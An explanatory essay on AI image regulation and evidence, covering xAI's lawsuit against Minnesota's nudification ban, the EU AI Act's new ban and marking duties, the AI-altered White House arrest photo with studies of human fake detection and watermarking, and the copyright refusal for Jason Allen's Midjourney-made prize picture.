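xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July and asked two days later for an emergency order against the law. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a timeline of the case, shows that the district court refused on 31 July, because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law. On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank also refused a longer-lasting injunction, mainly because of the delay and because xAI had not shown irreparable harm. He found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state, according to Law360's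 *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*.

On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, overrode him and put the law on hold while xAI appeals, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Press reports describe the whole law as paused, but xAI's original motion asked for protection only for itself, so it is unclear whether the pause also covers smaller nudifier sites.

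Neither court has said whether it thinks the law is constitutional. Frank did not discuss xAI's chances of winning, and the appeals judges gave no explanation. Courts normally consider those chances before granting this kind of order, so the appeals judges probably took the challenge seriously, but that is a guess.

xAI argues that the law violates the First Amendment, calling it an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech". A law is overbroad if it forbids a substantial amount of lawful speech along with unlawful speech. US courts usually uphold a law that restricts speech because of its content only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. Minnesota responds that its law is narrowly tailored to stop the spread of non-consensual sexual pictures, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (2026).

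Minnesota's law doesn't cover cartoons, text or nudes of invented people. Its biggest weakness is that it never mentions consent. An adult model who wanted an image generator to make nude pictures of herself from clothed ones could not lawfully get that service in Minnesota. The law also has no exception for matters of public concern, although Congress wrote one into the Take It Down Act. Stopping abuse doesn't require banning pictures that the person in them asked for, and Minnesota could fix this with one added sentence. If the judges find that the law goes too far, the lack of a consent exception seems to me the most likely reason.

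xAI also told the appeals court that its Grok Imagine tool has "rigorous protections" against sexualised images of real people. The Reuters tests in January give reason to doubt this, but they did not cover full nudity, and xAI has had months to improve its filters since then. Even a company with good filters has reason to fear a penalty for every miss, so this argument is better than Grok's record makes it look.

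### The EU's ban

The European Commission's November 2025 package of changes to the AI Act did not include a ban on nudifiers. The flood of undressed pictures on X followed. In March 2026 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added a ban, and the European Parliament put forward its own version, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced the start of the ban on 2 December 2026.

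The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds two practices to Article 5, the AI Act's list of forbidden uses. One is generating child sexual abuse material. The other is generating realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent.

A company may not put a system on the market if it is intended to produce such material, which covers dedicated nudifier apps. The ban also extends to general systems if this output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", users can get it without significant technical changes, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Some summaries use stronger wording, such as the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), which refers to "effective" safeguards. That might suggest that any failure breaks the law, but under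 the law's own wording a careful company whose filters sometimes fail may still comply.

The editor in the student's case had a lawful general purpose, so a regulator would have to ask whether its maker should have expected the request and what the maker had done to block it. If the student typed an instruction and got a nude, as Grok users got near-nudes, the maker would be in serious trouble. If he needed hours of trickery to get past filters as good as any other company's, the maker probably would not be, provided it fixed the hole once someone reported it. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

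This ban probably doesn't cover the student. It forbids a "deployer" to use a system to make such pictures, but the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. He would face national criminal law instead. A 2024 EU directive requires every member state, by June 2027, to make it a crime to publish manipulated sexual pictures, at least where serious harm is likely.

The classmate would also have to rely on other laws. The ban gives her no claim for damages, but she keeps her rights to her image, privacy and dignity under national law. To get the picture removed, she would report it to the network under the Digital Services Act, which Yokota (2026) reads alongside the new ban in *What does the EU ban on nonconsensual sexual AI content cover?* The Act requires networks to handle reports promptly but sets no 48-hour limit.

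The new rules close the gap that left Grok's own app and website outside the Digital Services Act. According to Orrick, the Commission's AI Office now has sole charge of AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and of those built into very large platforms. Grok seems to fit both descriptions, so one regulator can oversee it both on X and elsewhere.

### Adequate safeguards

The preamble to the EU text suggests safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering the output and tracking abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such pictures.

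This means a company is judged against its best competitors. Grok's rivals declined requests that it accepted in January, so xAI could hardly have called its filters state of the art then. The standard will also rise as filters improve. That seems right for a large company, but a small one may struggle to keep up. The preamble says only that measures should be reasonable for the specific system.

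The word "demonstrably" means a company needs test results. Testing whether a generator will make child abuse material could itself be a crime, so the EU text allows for such tests where national law permits them.

No one yet knows how many failures are too many. The Commission has published draft guidelines and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Until the guidelines are final, companies must follow a ban whose most important term is still vague. Still, a vague standard that considers how careful a company was seems fairer to me than Minnesota's, under which a company might have to prevent every failure.

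The laws also differ on how much nudity they require, which matters because many of the Grok pictures showed women in bikinis or underwear. The EU ban excludes partial nudity if the intimate parts are covered. The Take It Down Act uses an older federal definition that roughly requires bare genitals, a bare female nipple or sexual activity. Most bikini pictures would therefore be legal under both. Minnesota's ban borrows its definition from the state's sexual assault law, which counts the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast as intimate parts, so it may cover some swimwear pictures. That would help victims, but it also makes the law easier to attack as overbroad.

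The Take It Down Act applies to a fake only if it is "indistinguishable" from a real picture, so the student could argue that a caption saying "AI-generated" puts the picture outside the law. The argument is weak, because the picture itself still looks real, but the wording allows it. It would be harder to make under the EU text, where the only test is whether the person's face, voice or body looks credible, whatever the context.

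### Models with no operator

All of this assumes a company that can block requests. When someone runs an open-weight model at home, there is none.

The Take It Down Act works best here because it applies however the picture was made. The student commits the same crime, and the network has the same 48 hours to remove the picture, whether he used a commercial editor or a program on his own laptop.

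Minnesota's ban covers anyone who controls a website and lets users "download" software to nudify pictures, so it might apply to a site that hosts open-weight models. The site's lawyers could argue that it merely hosts other people's files, and Section 230 might protect it. They could also argue that running a model at home takes technical skill, though one-click tools have weakened that argument.

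The EU's AI Act exempts much open-source software from its rules, but not from its list of forbidden practices. According to its preamble, a maker's duty to correct misuse depends on how it released the system, for example as open source. So a company that publishes its model's weights has to build in safeguards beforehand, but isn't expected to fix copies on private machines. This is realistic, though it gives companies that gave up control a lighter continuing duty.

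A filter that users can turn off by changing a setting, like the one that came with Stable Diffusion, probably would not count as adequate, since that is hardly a "significant technical modification". Removing nude pictures from the training data is harder to undo because it changes what the model learns, but users can restore some of the model's ability to generate nudes by fine-tuning it. The Commission will need to decide in its guidelines whether such fine-tuning counts as a significant modification. If it does not, few open-weight image models could be safe to release in Europe. If it does, makers will have little reason to worry about what users add later, though anyone who publishes a version tuned for nudes would be marketing a nudifier and would break the ban.

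### User, platform or maker

The user has the clearest moral responsibility, and most countries' laws dealt with users first. Bailie's (2026) briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, found that a range of jurisdictions punish people who distribute sexual deepfakes, and that a smaller but growing number also punish those who make or request them. South Korea goes furthest among the briefing's examples, with up to seven years in prison for making such pictures and up to three for possessing or watching them.

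Punishment works reasonably well when the victim knows who did it, as the classmate probably would. It works much worse against anonymous strangers, and no police force could investigate as many requests as Grok answered in January. Some of those responsible would be abroad.

The main strength of the 48-hour rule is that platforms can act without finding the culprit. But the victim must first discover the picture and report it, possibly on several networks, while other people are already looking at it. A platform can't tell from a picture whether the person consented, so it would be a mistake to make platforms liable before anyone has complained.

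Only the tool's maker can stop the picture from being made. Prevention also takes the maker the least effort, because one filter covers every user. The Take It Down Act places none of the burden on makers of hosted tools, and I think they should carry some of it. Britain has gone further than a fine, with new offences that cover nudification tools. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) is guidance for police on these offences.

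The strongest objection to putting a duty on makers is that companies would also block legitimate nudity, including art, medicine and consensual adult work. The EU law answers this fairly well, because it makes exceptions for consent and medical treatment and tolerates some failures. But it should have given victims a right to sue, as Minnesota did, because regulators with few staff and many companies to watch will miss most individual cases.

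The makers of these tools cannot help when a student generates a picture on his own laptop and never posts it. In May 2026 a Minnesota senator introduced a separate bill, the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 5271* (2026), that would make it a crime for anyone to nudify an image of another person. Unlike the ban on the tools, this bill would apply to the student.

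## Faked news photographs and the marks meant to expose them

In January 2026, the White House posted a realistic fake picture of a woman in tears, though she had been calm. Laws against sexual deepfakes don't cover such a picture, because she was fully dressed. The original survives, and journalists checked the fake for a hidden mark, so the case is a fairly good example of how people find out that a news photograph is false.

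### The arrest photograph

On 22 January federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer in Minnesota, over a protest that had interrupted a church service in Saint Paul. One of the church's pastors is a local official of Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that arrests and deports migrants. At 10:21 a.m. Eastern time Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, posted on X a photo of the arrest in which Levy Armstrong has a neutral expression. At 10:54 the official White House account posted a version in which she is weeping, with text calling her a "far-left agitator".

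The Journal's *White House shares altered image showing arrest of civil rights attorney*, a reprint of an Associated Press fact check, explains how reporters ruled out that the two pictures were taken at different moments. In both, the badge on the person behind Levy Armstrong hangs in the same position, and the same lights shine through the curtain. Her lawyer, Jordan Kushner, was at the arrest and said she was calm throughout. Levy Armstrong released her own video of the arrest the next day, according to Fortune (2026).

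It is less clear which tool altered the picture. Google puts hidden marks, called SynthID, into pictures that its AI tools make or edit. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) reports that Google's checker first found that Google's tools had manipulated the picture. When the reporters repeated the test at Google's request, they got inconsistent answers, including one that the weeping version was authentic. Google said it was trying to understand the discrepancy but did not explain it. CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest* reports that Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, said someone had probably edited the photo with AI, though he could not say how.

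When reporters asked about the picture, the White House referred them to a post by its deputy communications director, Kaelan Dorr: "Enforcement of the law will continue. The memes will continue." TheWrap reports that the White House also confirmed to CNN fact-checker Daniel Dale that the picture was fake.

Dorr defends the picture as a joke. The administration had posted plenty of AI pictures that nobody would take literally, many of them cartoonlike, as Fortune notes. But this one was photorealistic and had no label or visible watermark, according to NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist*. It also appeared 33 minutes after a real photo of the same moment. Someone who saw only the White House's post could not have known it was a joke.

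Defence lawyers who spoke to The Intercept disagreed about how much harm the picture did. Jeffrey Lichtman said the tears made her look weak and scared, which some people might take for guilt. He said he would use the picture as evidence of a political prosecution. Ron Kuby did not expect a judge to impose a meaningful sanction and thought the federal charges were the real outrage. Kuby is probably right about the sanction, but the picture was aimed at the public rather than the court.

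### Can people tell?

The fact-checkers' job was easy because Noem had already posted the original. Readers who see only the fake have to judge it by eye, and researchers have tested how well people can do this.

In one of the best-known early experiments, published in 2022, Farid and the psychologist Sophie Nightingale asked people to tell real faces from faces made by StyleGAN2, an older type of generator than today's diffusion models. People did slightly worse than chance. A second group, which received training and feedback, got only 59% right, according to Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces*. A third group rated the fake faces 7.7% more trustworthy than the real ones. Nightingale and Farid suggest this is because the generated faces are close to average, and people tend to trust average faces.

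Microsoft researchers later built an online quiz, "Real or Not", and analysed a week of games from August 2024. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) reports that players judged 62% of pictures correctly. About two thirds of the pictures were AI-made, so a player who answered "AI" every time would have scored about 67%. The three pictures that fooled the most people were all real photographs. The one most often misjudged, with 12.6% of answers correct, showed American soldiers in Afghanistan in strange light beside a helicopter whose blades seemed frozen.

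The quiz also included inpainted photographs, in which AI had generated only one area, and players spotted these less than half the time. This result is the most relevant to the arrest photograph, where most of the scene was unaltered and a viewer would have had to notice that one face was wrong.

More recent experiments on portraits have reached very different results. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (2025), Kramer, Jones and colleagues gave ChatGPT real portraits and asked it for matching pictures of invented people. Participants recognised only about 20% of the fakes. They did little better with fakes of famous actors, and knowing an actor's face well did not help. Seeing two genuine photos of the actor alongside helped somewhat. In the last experiment, people saw three pictures and had to say which one, if any, was fake, so someone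 guessing would be right a quarter of the time.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, also used ChatGPT to make counterparts of real portraits, taken from the same public collection as those in Kramer's first experiment. Their participants got 85% right. Two differences in method probably explain much of the gap. Kim and Kim gave people four practice pictures with the answers, while Kramer's participants had no feedback. Kramer and colleagues also adjusted the colour, contrast and blur of each fake to match the real photo. People in Kim and Kim's study who looked for odd texture or a painting-like finish did better, and those adjustments may have hidden such clues. A forger could make the same adjustments to a fake news photo in any photo editor.

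Accuracy also fell steeply with age in Kim and Kim's study, especially among people using phones. In a later analysis of the same experiment, accuracy was about 88% for people in their twenties and 66% for those in their sixties.

Results also depend on how researchers choose the fakes. For *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), Pavão generated several versions of each picture and kept only the most convincing, reasonably assuming that people who post fakes do the same. His participants did barely better than chance. People did considerably better in a much larger test described by Kellogg Insight, the research magazine of Northwestern University's business school. The paper on that test, *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), reports that 34% of people who saw at least ten pictures got at least nine of the first ten right.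 About 1% would have done so by guessing, so some people are good at spotting fakes.

*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) is the closest experiment to everyday evidence. It used 200 real photos of the kind people submit in disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts, and six recent generators recreated each one. Participants caught 93% of the fakes from the weakest generator, Qwen-Image-Plus, but only 48.5% of those from Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image and 51% of those from Flux 2 Max.

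| Experiment | People | Pictures | Correct | By guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightingale and Farid, in Lancaster University | 315 | StyleGAN2 faces and real faces | 48% | 50% |
| Roca and colleagues | About 12,500 | Mixed subjects, several generators | 62% | 50% |
| Kellogg Insight | Over 50,000 | Diffusion-model pictures and real photos | 76% of fakes, 74% of real photos | 50% |
| Kramer and colleagues, invented people | 110 | Portraits | 43% | 50% |
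| The same, famous actors | 115 | Portraits | 52% | 50% |
| The same, beside two real photos | 127 | Portraits | 58% | 50% |
| The same, three pictures at once | 120 | Portraits | 41% | 25% |
| Pavão | 165 | Hand-picked Midjourney pictures of people | 54% | 50% |
| Kim and Kim | 1,664 | Portraits | 85% | 50% |
| Tan and colleagues | 136 | Evidence photos, six generators | 65% | 50% |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that people often do no better than chance at identifying deepfakes. That is true of the best fakes, but the table shows that results depend heavily on which fakes researchers choose and how much they polish them. The participants in these studies all knew that some pictures were fake and were looking for them. People scrolling through X usually aren't looking for fakes, so they would probably do worse.

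People also mistake real pictures for fakes. Tan's participants called 35.8% of the real photos fake, and more than half of the real receipts. Suppose one picture in a hundred is fake and people judge as Tan's participants did. Out of 1,000 pictures, they would catch 6 or 7 of the 10 fakes and reject about 354 of the 990 genuine ones. People would be less suspicious in ordinary life, where nobody has told them to expect so many fakes, but urging everyone to be more sceptical could still lead them to reject many more genuine pictures than fakes.

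AI models are getting better at spotting fakes. In Tan's tests, four chatbots never called a real photo fake, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the Gemini 3 Pro Image fakes. A few months later, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8% on Kim and Kim's portraits, while people in their twenties scored 88.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 caught every fake but also rejected 23% of the real photos. Across all 19 models in the study, about a quarter of the answers changed at least once when the researchers repeated the test with different example pictures. The fakes date from July 2025, a year before the models that caught them, and the models may do much worse on images from newer generators.

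### The liar's dividend

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught in a genuine photo or recording can say it is fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the "liar's dividend". *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) applies the idea to the International Criminal Court. A commander faced with a video of himself giving an unlawful order could say that someone had cloned his voice. Even if the judges didn't believe him, the claim could help him, because the prosecution might have to spend time and money proving the video is genuine.

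Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether the tactic works in politics. They ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, who read or watched news stories about real politicians' scandals and then saw responses the researchers had invented. In these, the politician either suggested that nobody can be sure what is true any more or tried to rally supporters by blaming the story on opponents.

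Both strategies raised support for the politician among different partisan groups. False denials also worked better than apologising or staying silent, which is bad for accountability because a politician who cares only about support does better by lying. Schiff and colleagues found that the denials worked against written reports but were largely ineffective against video, and that they did not lower people's trust in the media. In one experiment, a fact check could wipe out the gain in support.

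The video result is more reassuring, but it may not last. The experiments were complete by 2023, when most people had seen few convincing AI videos. Viewers who now see them every week may find it easier to believe that a damaging clip is fake. Schiff and colleagues tested text and video but not photographs, which have been easy to fake for longer, so photographs may not withstand claims of fakery as well as video did.

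Journalists and researchers now worry about people doubting real images at least as much as about people believing fakes. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reported before the American midterm elections that experts feared voters would start to doubt what is real. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, reports in *What's the harm?* (2026) that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything it examines. Its staff choose which items to check, so the figure doesn't apply to all pictures online, but it makes it easier for a liar to claim plausibly that a real picture is AI-generated.

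*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that denial may be the larger harm. It cites 2017 research which found that fake news mostly reached people who already agreed with it and changed few minds. If the same is true of AI fakes, they matter mainly because they give people an excuse to disbelieve genuine evidence. This seems plausible for elections but fits the arrest photograph less well, because that fake directly hurt the woman in it, whether or not it changed anyone's politics.

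The same case shows how false denials hurt honest people. Kushner told reporters that any picture of his client crying was manipulated, but a lawyer might say the same about a genuine photo. Kushner was right, but he needed her husband's video to prove it. Farid said the White House had also made it harder for the public to trust anything else it posts. If it later publishes a genuine photo of a crying protester, her lawyer can point to this one to cast doubt on it.

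### Signed records and hidden watermarks

Provenance marking should make such arguments easier to settle. It attaches information about how a picture was made to the picture itself, so people don't have to judge by eye.

The main standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. Companies usually show these records to the public as "Content Credentials". When a camera or editing program that supports the standard saves a picture, it records the device or program used and any edits. It then computes a hash, a short code derived from the picture's data that changes if the data changes, and signs the record and the hash with a secret key belonging to the camera maker, software company or newsroom. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key and recompute the hash to see whether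 the picture has changed.

A valid record proves that the holder of the key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but the photographer could still have staged the scene or taken a picture of a screen. A picture with no record may be real or fake.

The record is also easily lost. It is normally stored in the file alongside the pixels, so a screenshot, which is a new file, does not contain it. Many websites and messaging apps remove it when they compress uploaded pictures. If someone edits the picture in a program that does not support the standard, the hash no longer matches. Most of this happens without any intent to deceive, so a missing record is weak evidence of a fake.

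A hidden watermark is inside the picture itself. SynthID makes changes to the pixels that are too faint for people to see, and a detector program looks for the pattern. The mark usually survives a screenshot, moderate cropping and ordinary compression. Heavy editing, severe shrinking or running the picture through another generator can weaken it too much for the detector to find.

A clear detection is good evidence that a tool using SynthID made or edited the picture, but it doesn't show what the tool changed or who asked for it. If the detector finds nothing, the picture may still be fake, because the mark may have worn away or the faker may have used another company's tool. No watermark test could therefore justify the later verdict that the White House's picture was "authentic". The detector works with probabilities, so a weakened mark could explain why the answers varied, but Google has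 not said whether that happened.

Both methods depend on cooperation, because users of an open-weight model can switch off the marking as well as its filters. Marks will therefore expose careless fakers far more often than careful ones.

Signing may also make the liar's dividend worse for anyone who does not sign. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* measures the dividend as one minus the probability that an unsigned recording is genuine. A simple version of the calculation shows how this works. Let $g$ be the share of all recordings that are genuine and $s$ the share of genuine ones that carry a valid signature, and assume that forgers can never get one. Then

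$$P(\text{genuine} \mid \text{unsigned}) = \frac{g\,(1-s)}{g\,(1-s) + (1-g)}$$

If nine recordings in ten are genuine and none are signed, an unsigned recording has a 90% chance of being genuine. If 90% of genuine recordings are signed and no fakes are, that chance falls to about 47%. A politician can then hardly deny a signed recording, but can say that an unsigned one is more likely fake than not.

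*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats this as a penalty for not signing, which would push people to adopt the standard. That is fair to a government or a newspaper, which can buy the right cameras, but harsher on a bystander with an old phone or a witness who strips the record from a file for her own safety. Such people often produce the best evidence against the powerful. For court cases, Tan and colleagues recommend combining these records with trained human reviewers and AI screening, which would at least give an unsigned photo another way to be believed.

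### The EU's marking duty

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer generators of text, images, audio or video to add machine-readable marks to the output, so that others can detect that AI made or altered it. The marking method must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other systems, as far as technically feasible. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, according to Orrick. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

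The law does not apply to tools that only assist with standard editing or that do not substantially change the picture or its meaning. A program that brightens a dark photo does not have to mark it, but one that turns a calm face into a weeping one should, because that changes how people understand the event. Many other edits are harder to classify, such as removing a passer-by or sharpening a blurred face, and companies will need guidance on them.

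The law does not specify which marks to use, so the European Commission has turned to a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply. The first draft, published in December 2025, proposed that companies use signed records and invisible watermarks together, because no single method met all the law's requirements. This is sensible, since a screenshot that removes the record will usually leave the watermark. The draft also asked companies to provide free tools for the public to check pictures. These tools need to be more consistent than the one The Intercept used, or liars will be able to cite their wrong results as evidence.

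Article 50 covers open-source generators too, so their makers must build marking in even though users can remove it.

A machine-readable mark does little for readers unless somebody shows it to them. If the White House's picture did contain a SynthID mark, as the first test indicated, then the generator's maker had done roughly what Article 50(2) requires, yet people scrolling through X still saw only a weeping woman. Article 50(4) requires whoever publishes a deepfake to disclose that it is one, unless they use the generator for personal, non-professional purposes. Publishers of satire and art must also disclose the fake, but can do so in a way that does not spoil the work. A government office in the EU that posted such a picture and called it a meme would still have to tell people that it was not real.

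Neither part of Article 50 requires social networks to read the marks in uploaded pictures and display them. The Digital Services Act lists prominent deepfake labels among the measures very large platforms can take to reduce risks, but leaves them some choice of measures. Requiring the largest networks to keep and show the marks would be a modest addition. It would help most with pictures like this one, which someone made with an ordinary commercial tool and posted without much effort to hide its origin.

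## The Colorado State Fair prize and the question of who is the author

In August 2022 a picture made with an image generator won a first prize at the Colorado State Fair. It showed no real person or event, so it could not mislead anyone about what had happened the way the White House's picture of the weeping lawyer did. People argued about whether the man who entered it deserved to win, and later about whether the law should treat him as its author.

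### How Jason Allen made the picture

Jason Allen, then 39, owned a company in Pueblo West, Colorado, that made tabletop games and commissioned pictures from human artists. Roose (2022) reports in *An A.I.-Generated Picture Won an Art Prize. Artists Aren’t Happy* that Allen wondered how the new image generators would compare with those artists. That summer he got access to Midjourney, a diffusion model that people used by typing prompts into a chat server.

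Allen wanted "a Victorian-style woman in a frilly dress wearing a space helmet", according to Hyperallergic's *AI Beats Out Human Artists at Art Competition*. Midjourney returned four pictures for each prompt, and he could accept one, ask for four variations on it or write a new prompt. He worked for about 80 hours, and later told the U.S. Copyright Office that he had entered prompts and revisions at least 624 times. Press reports put the output at about 900 images, but 624 rounds of four would make almost 2,500, so the 900 figure probably counts something else, perhaps sets of four.

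The U.S. Copyright Office's *Second Request for Reconsideration for Refusal to Register Théâtre D’opéra Spatial* (2023) describes what he did next. In Photoshop, he erased a crack in the floor, a misshapen tower, a dark scar in the cityscape and a blemish in the sky. He filled the gaps with "content-aware" tools, which produce matching material with little or no direction, and then used brushes and blurring and sharpening tools. Finally, he enlarged the picture with Gigapixel AI. AI Business' *Art Generated by AI Wins First Prize at Colorado State Fair* reports his estimate that he refined "at least 10%" of the image in Photoshop.

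He finished three pictures, printed them on canvas and paid $11 to enter each one, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Art Made With Artificial Intelligence Wins at State Fair*. The winner, "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial" (roughly, "space opera theatre"), shows figures in a Baroque hall looking through a round window at a sunlit landscape.

### The rules and the judges

Allen entered the "Digital Arts/Digitally-Manipulated Photography" category. The rules in the Colorado State Fair's *Fine Arts Exhibition* (2022) counted a work as digital art if the artist had used digital technology at any stage of making or presenting it, so Allen's entry plainly fitted the category. The rules also required entries to be "original artwork", but they did not define that term or mention AI.

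Allen competed in the division for emerging artists, the lower of two, which is mainly for students and amateurs. His category, one of eight in the division, had 18 pictures by 11 people, and first prize was $300. Best of Show was a separate award. Headlines about AI winning the state's art competition were therefore somewhat exaggerated.

Allen entered as "Jason M. Allen via Midjourney". Olga Robak, a spokeswoman for the state agriculture department, which oversees the fair, told Roose that this was adequate disclosure. The two judges, Cal Duran and Dagny McKinley, did not know that Midjourney was an AI program, but both said afterwards that they would have given Allen first place anyway. McKinley told Hyperallergic that the picture's story had drawn her to it, and later called AI "one more tool", according to CORDIS. Duran said he thought the artist had "a voice".

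### Four complaints from artists

After Allen posted his win on Midjourney's chat server, the news reached Twitter, where many artists were furious. They accused him of deception, doing too little work, relying on other people's art and helping to destroy artists' jobs.

The accusation that Allen deceived the fair is mostly wrong. He named the program on his entry although no rule required it. But the judges didn't know what Midjourney was, and he could easily have added that it was AI. They later said they would have chosen the picture anyway, which is some evidence in his favor, though by then they were defending their decision in public. Since 2023 the fair has required entrants to disclose AI use, which largely solves the problem.

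Allen was less open with the Copyright Office. His application, filed on 21 September 2022, named him as the sole author and did not mention AI. The Office did not publish its guidance on AI-generated material until March 2023, which partly excuses the omission, but its rules already required applicants to identify any substantial material they had not created.

The complaint about effort is harder to judge. Allen put in eighty hours for a $300 prize, so critics who said he had merely pressed a button were mistaken. But he spent much of that time describing pictures and choosing among them, which takes quite different skills from drawing or painting on a screen. Robak defended the award by pointing out that people once dismissed photography as pushing a button. However, the fair gives photography its own category and bars heavily edited photographs from it, so her comparison supports judging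 generated pictures separately.

Officials said in 2023 that they might add an AI category. The Colorado State Fair's *2026 Fine Arts Exhibition Competition and Entry Requirements* (2026) still groups AI-generated pictures with other digital art, though it now names them explicitly. Smithsonian magazine reported that artists who had not used AI won both digital divisions in 2023, the year after Allen's win, and that the only AI-generated picture to place, Lise Swanson's "Sedimental", came third among the professionals.

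Jessica Hair, who placed third in the 2022 contest, asked whether the program's creator should share the credit, according to downes.ca. Other artists thought the people whose pictures were used to train it also deserved credit. In August 2022, the digital artist RJ Palmer had complained that such a program was "explicitly trained on current working artists". This complaint is mainly against the companies that make generators, and artists have since sued over it in *Andersen v. Stability AI*.

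Allen's share of the blame depends partly on whether he put living artists' names in his prompts. Nobody can check, because he has kept the prompts secret, even from the Copyright Office. He told the Office only that they included, among other things, terms for a "style/era". He also wrote that publishing them could be like explaining a magic trick, which "seems far less impressive" once people know how it works. This makes his secrecy look rather self-serving, because he relies on the same prompts as proof of his creativity.

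The cartoonist Matt Bors said that to illustrators it felt as though someone had "eliminated the need to hire the illustrator". Allen told Roose that he sympathised, but that artists should blame companies that choose to replace them, not people who make art with the tools. The distinction is reasonable, but Allen ran a company that hired artists and had tried Midjourney partly to compare it with them, so he was among those who would be making that choice. No illustrator lost a job because of the prize itself. Allen also said, "Art is dead, dude. It's over. A.I. won. Humans lost," which did not make his sympathy more convincing.

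From 2023 the fair's rules also defined original art as something made "directly by an artist’s hand or a tool controlled by their hand(s)" (Colorado State Fair, 2023). The 2026 rules keep this definition and also accept AI-generated pictures. These two provisions are consistent only if a generator is a tool that its user controls, but the Copyright Office had concluded that Allen did not control Midjourney in the way authorship requires.

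### The refusal to register the picture

In the United States, copyright begins when someone creates a work, whether or not they register it, but a registration certificate creates a legal presumption that the copyright is valid. The Copyright Office knew from the press that Allen had used Midjourney, so the examiner asked him how he had made the picture and then asked him to exclude the parts Midjourney generated. Allen declined, and the Office refused his application in December 2022. He twice asked it to reconsider, and its Review Board issued the final refusal on 5 September 2023.

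The Board found that Allen's picture contained more than a trivial amount of AI-generated material, which he had to disclaim. It did not decide that a picture made with AI can never have copyright. A short statement on the form would have been enough to disclaim the material, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that he "likely could have successfully registered" the picture if he had done so.

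Allen had good reason to refuse the Office's terms, because registration would have covered only his own changes, such as a repaired floor and a cleaner sky. Anyone could still have copied the hall, the figures and the light. Even his changes might not have qualified. The Office accepted in June 2023 that his Photoshop work was creative enough, but the Board left the question open and noted that the filling tool generates material by itself.

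Allen also argued that he had "transformed" the raw image, as fair use permits. The Board replied that fair use, which allows some unlicensed copying, concerns the use of other people's work and does not decide who owns a new one. He warned that without copyright such pictures would fall into a "void of ownership". The Board answered that Congress had set the limits of copyright and the Office could not extend them. That answer is legally sound, but it leaves open whether the limits are wise. The limits may help illustrators a little, because a company that wants exclusive rights in a picture has a reason to hire a person to make it.

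### The human authorship rule

The Copyright Act of 1976 protects "original works of authorship", and American courts have consistently read this to require a human author. They have refused copyright claims over a wildflower garden and photographs taken by a monkey. One court allowed protection for a book that its publishers attributed to spiritual beings, but only because people had selected and arranged the revelations.

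The courts applied the rule to AI in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register copyright in a picture and named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its author. The Copyright Office refused, and in 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the refusal. The judges noted that copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and that some rights pass to the author's surviving spouse or children. A machine has no lifespan in that sense and no family, so these provisions make sense only if authors are people.

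The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). The ruling stands, but it does not bind the court in Colorado where Allen has sued, and declining the appeal does not mean that the justices agree with the ruling.

Thaler had also made the question easy to decide by naming a machine as the author. Allen argues that he is the author and that Midjourney was his tool, so a judge could follow *Thaler* and still rule for Allen. Allen nevertheless hired Thaler's lawyer in April 2025, according to Law360's page tracking *Allen v. Perlmutter*.

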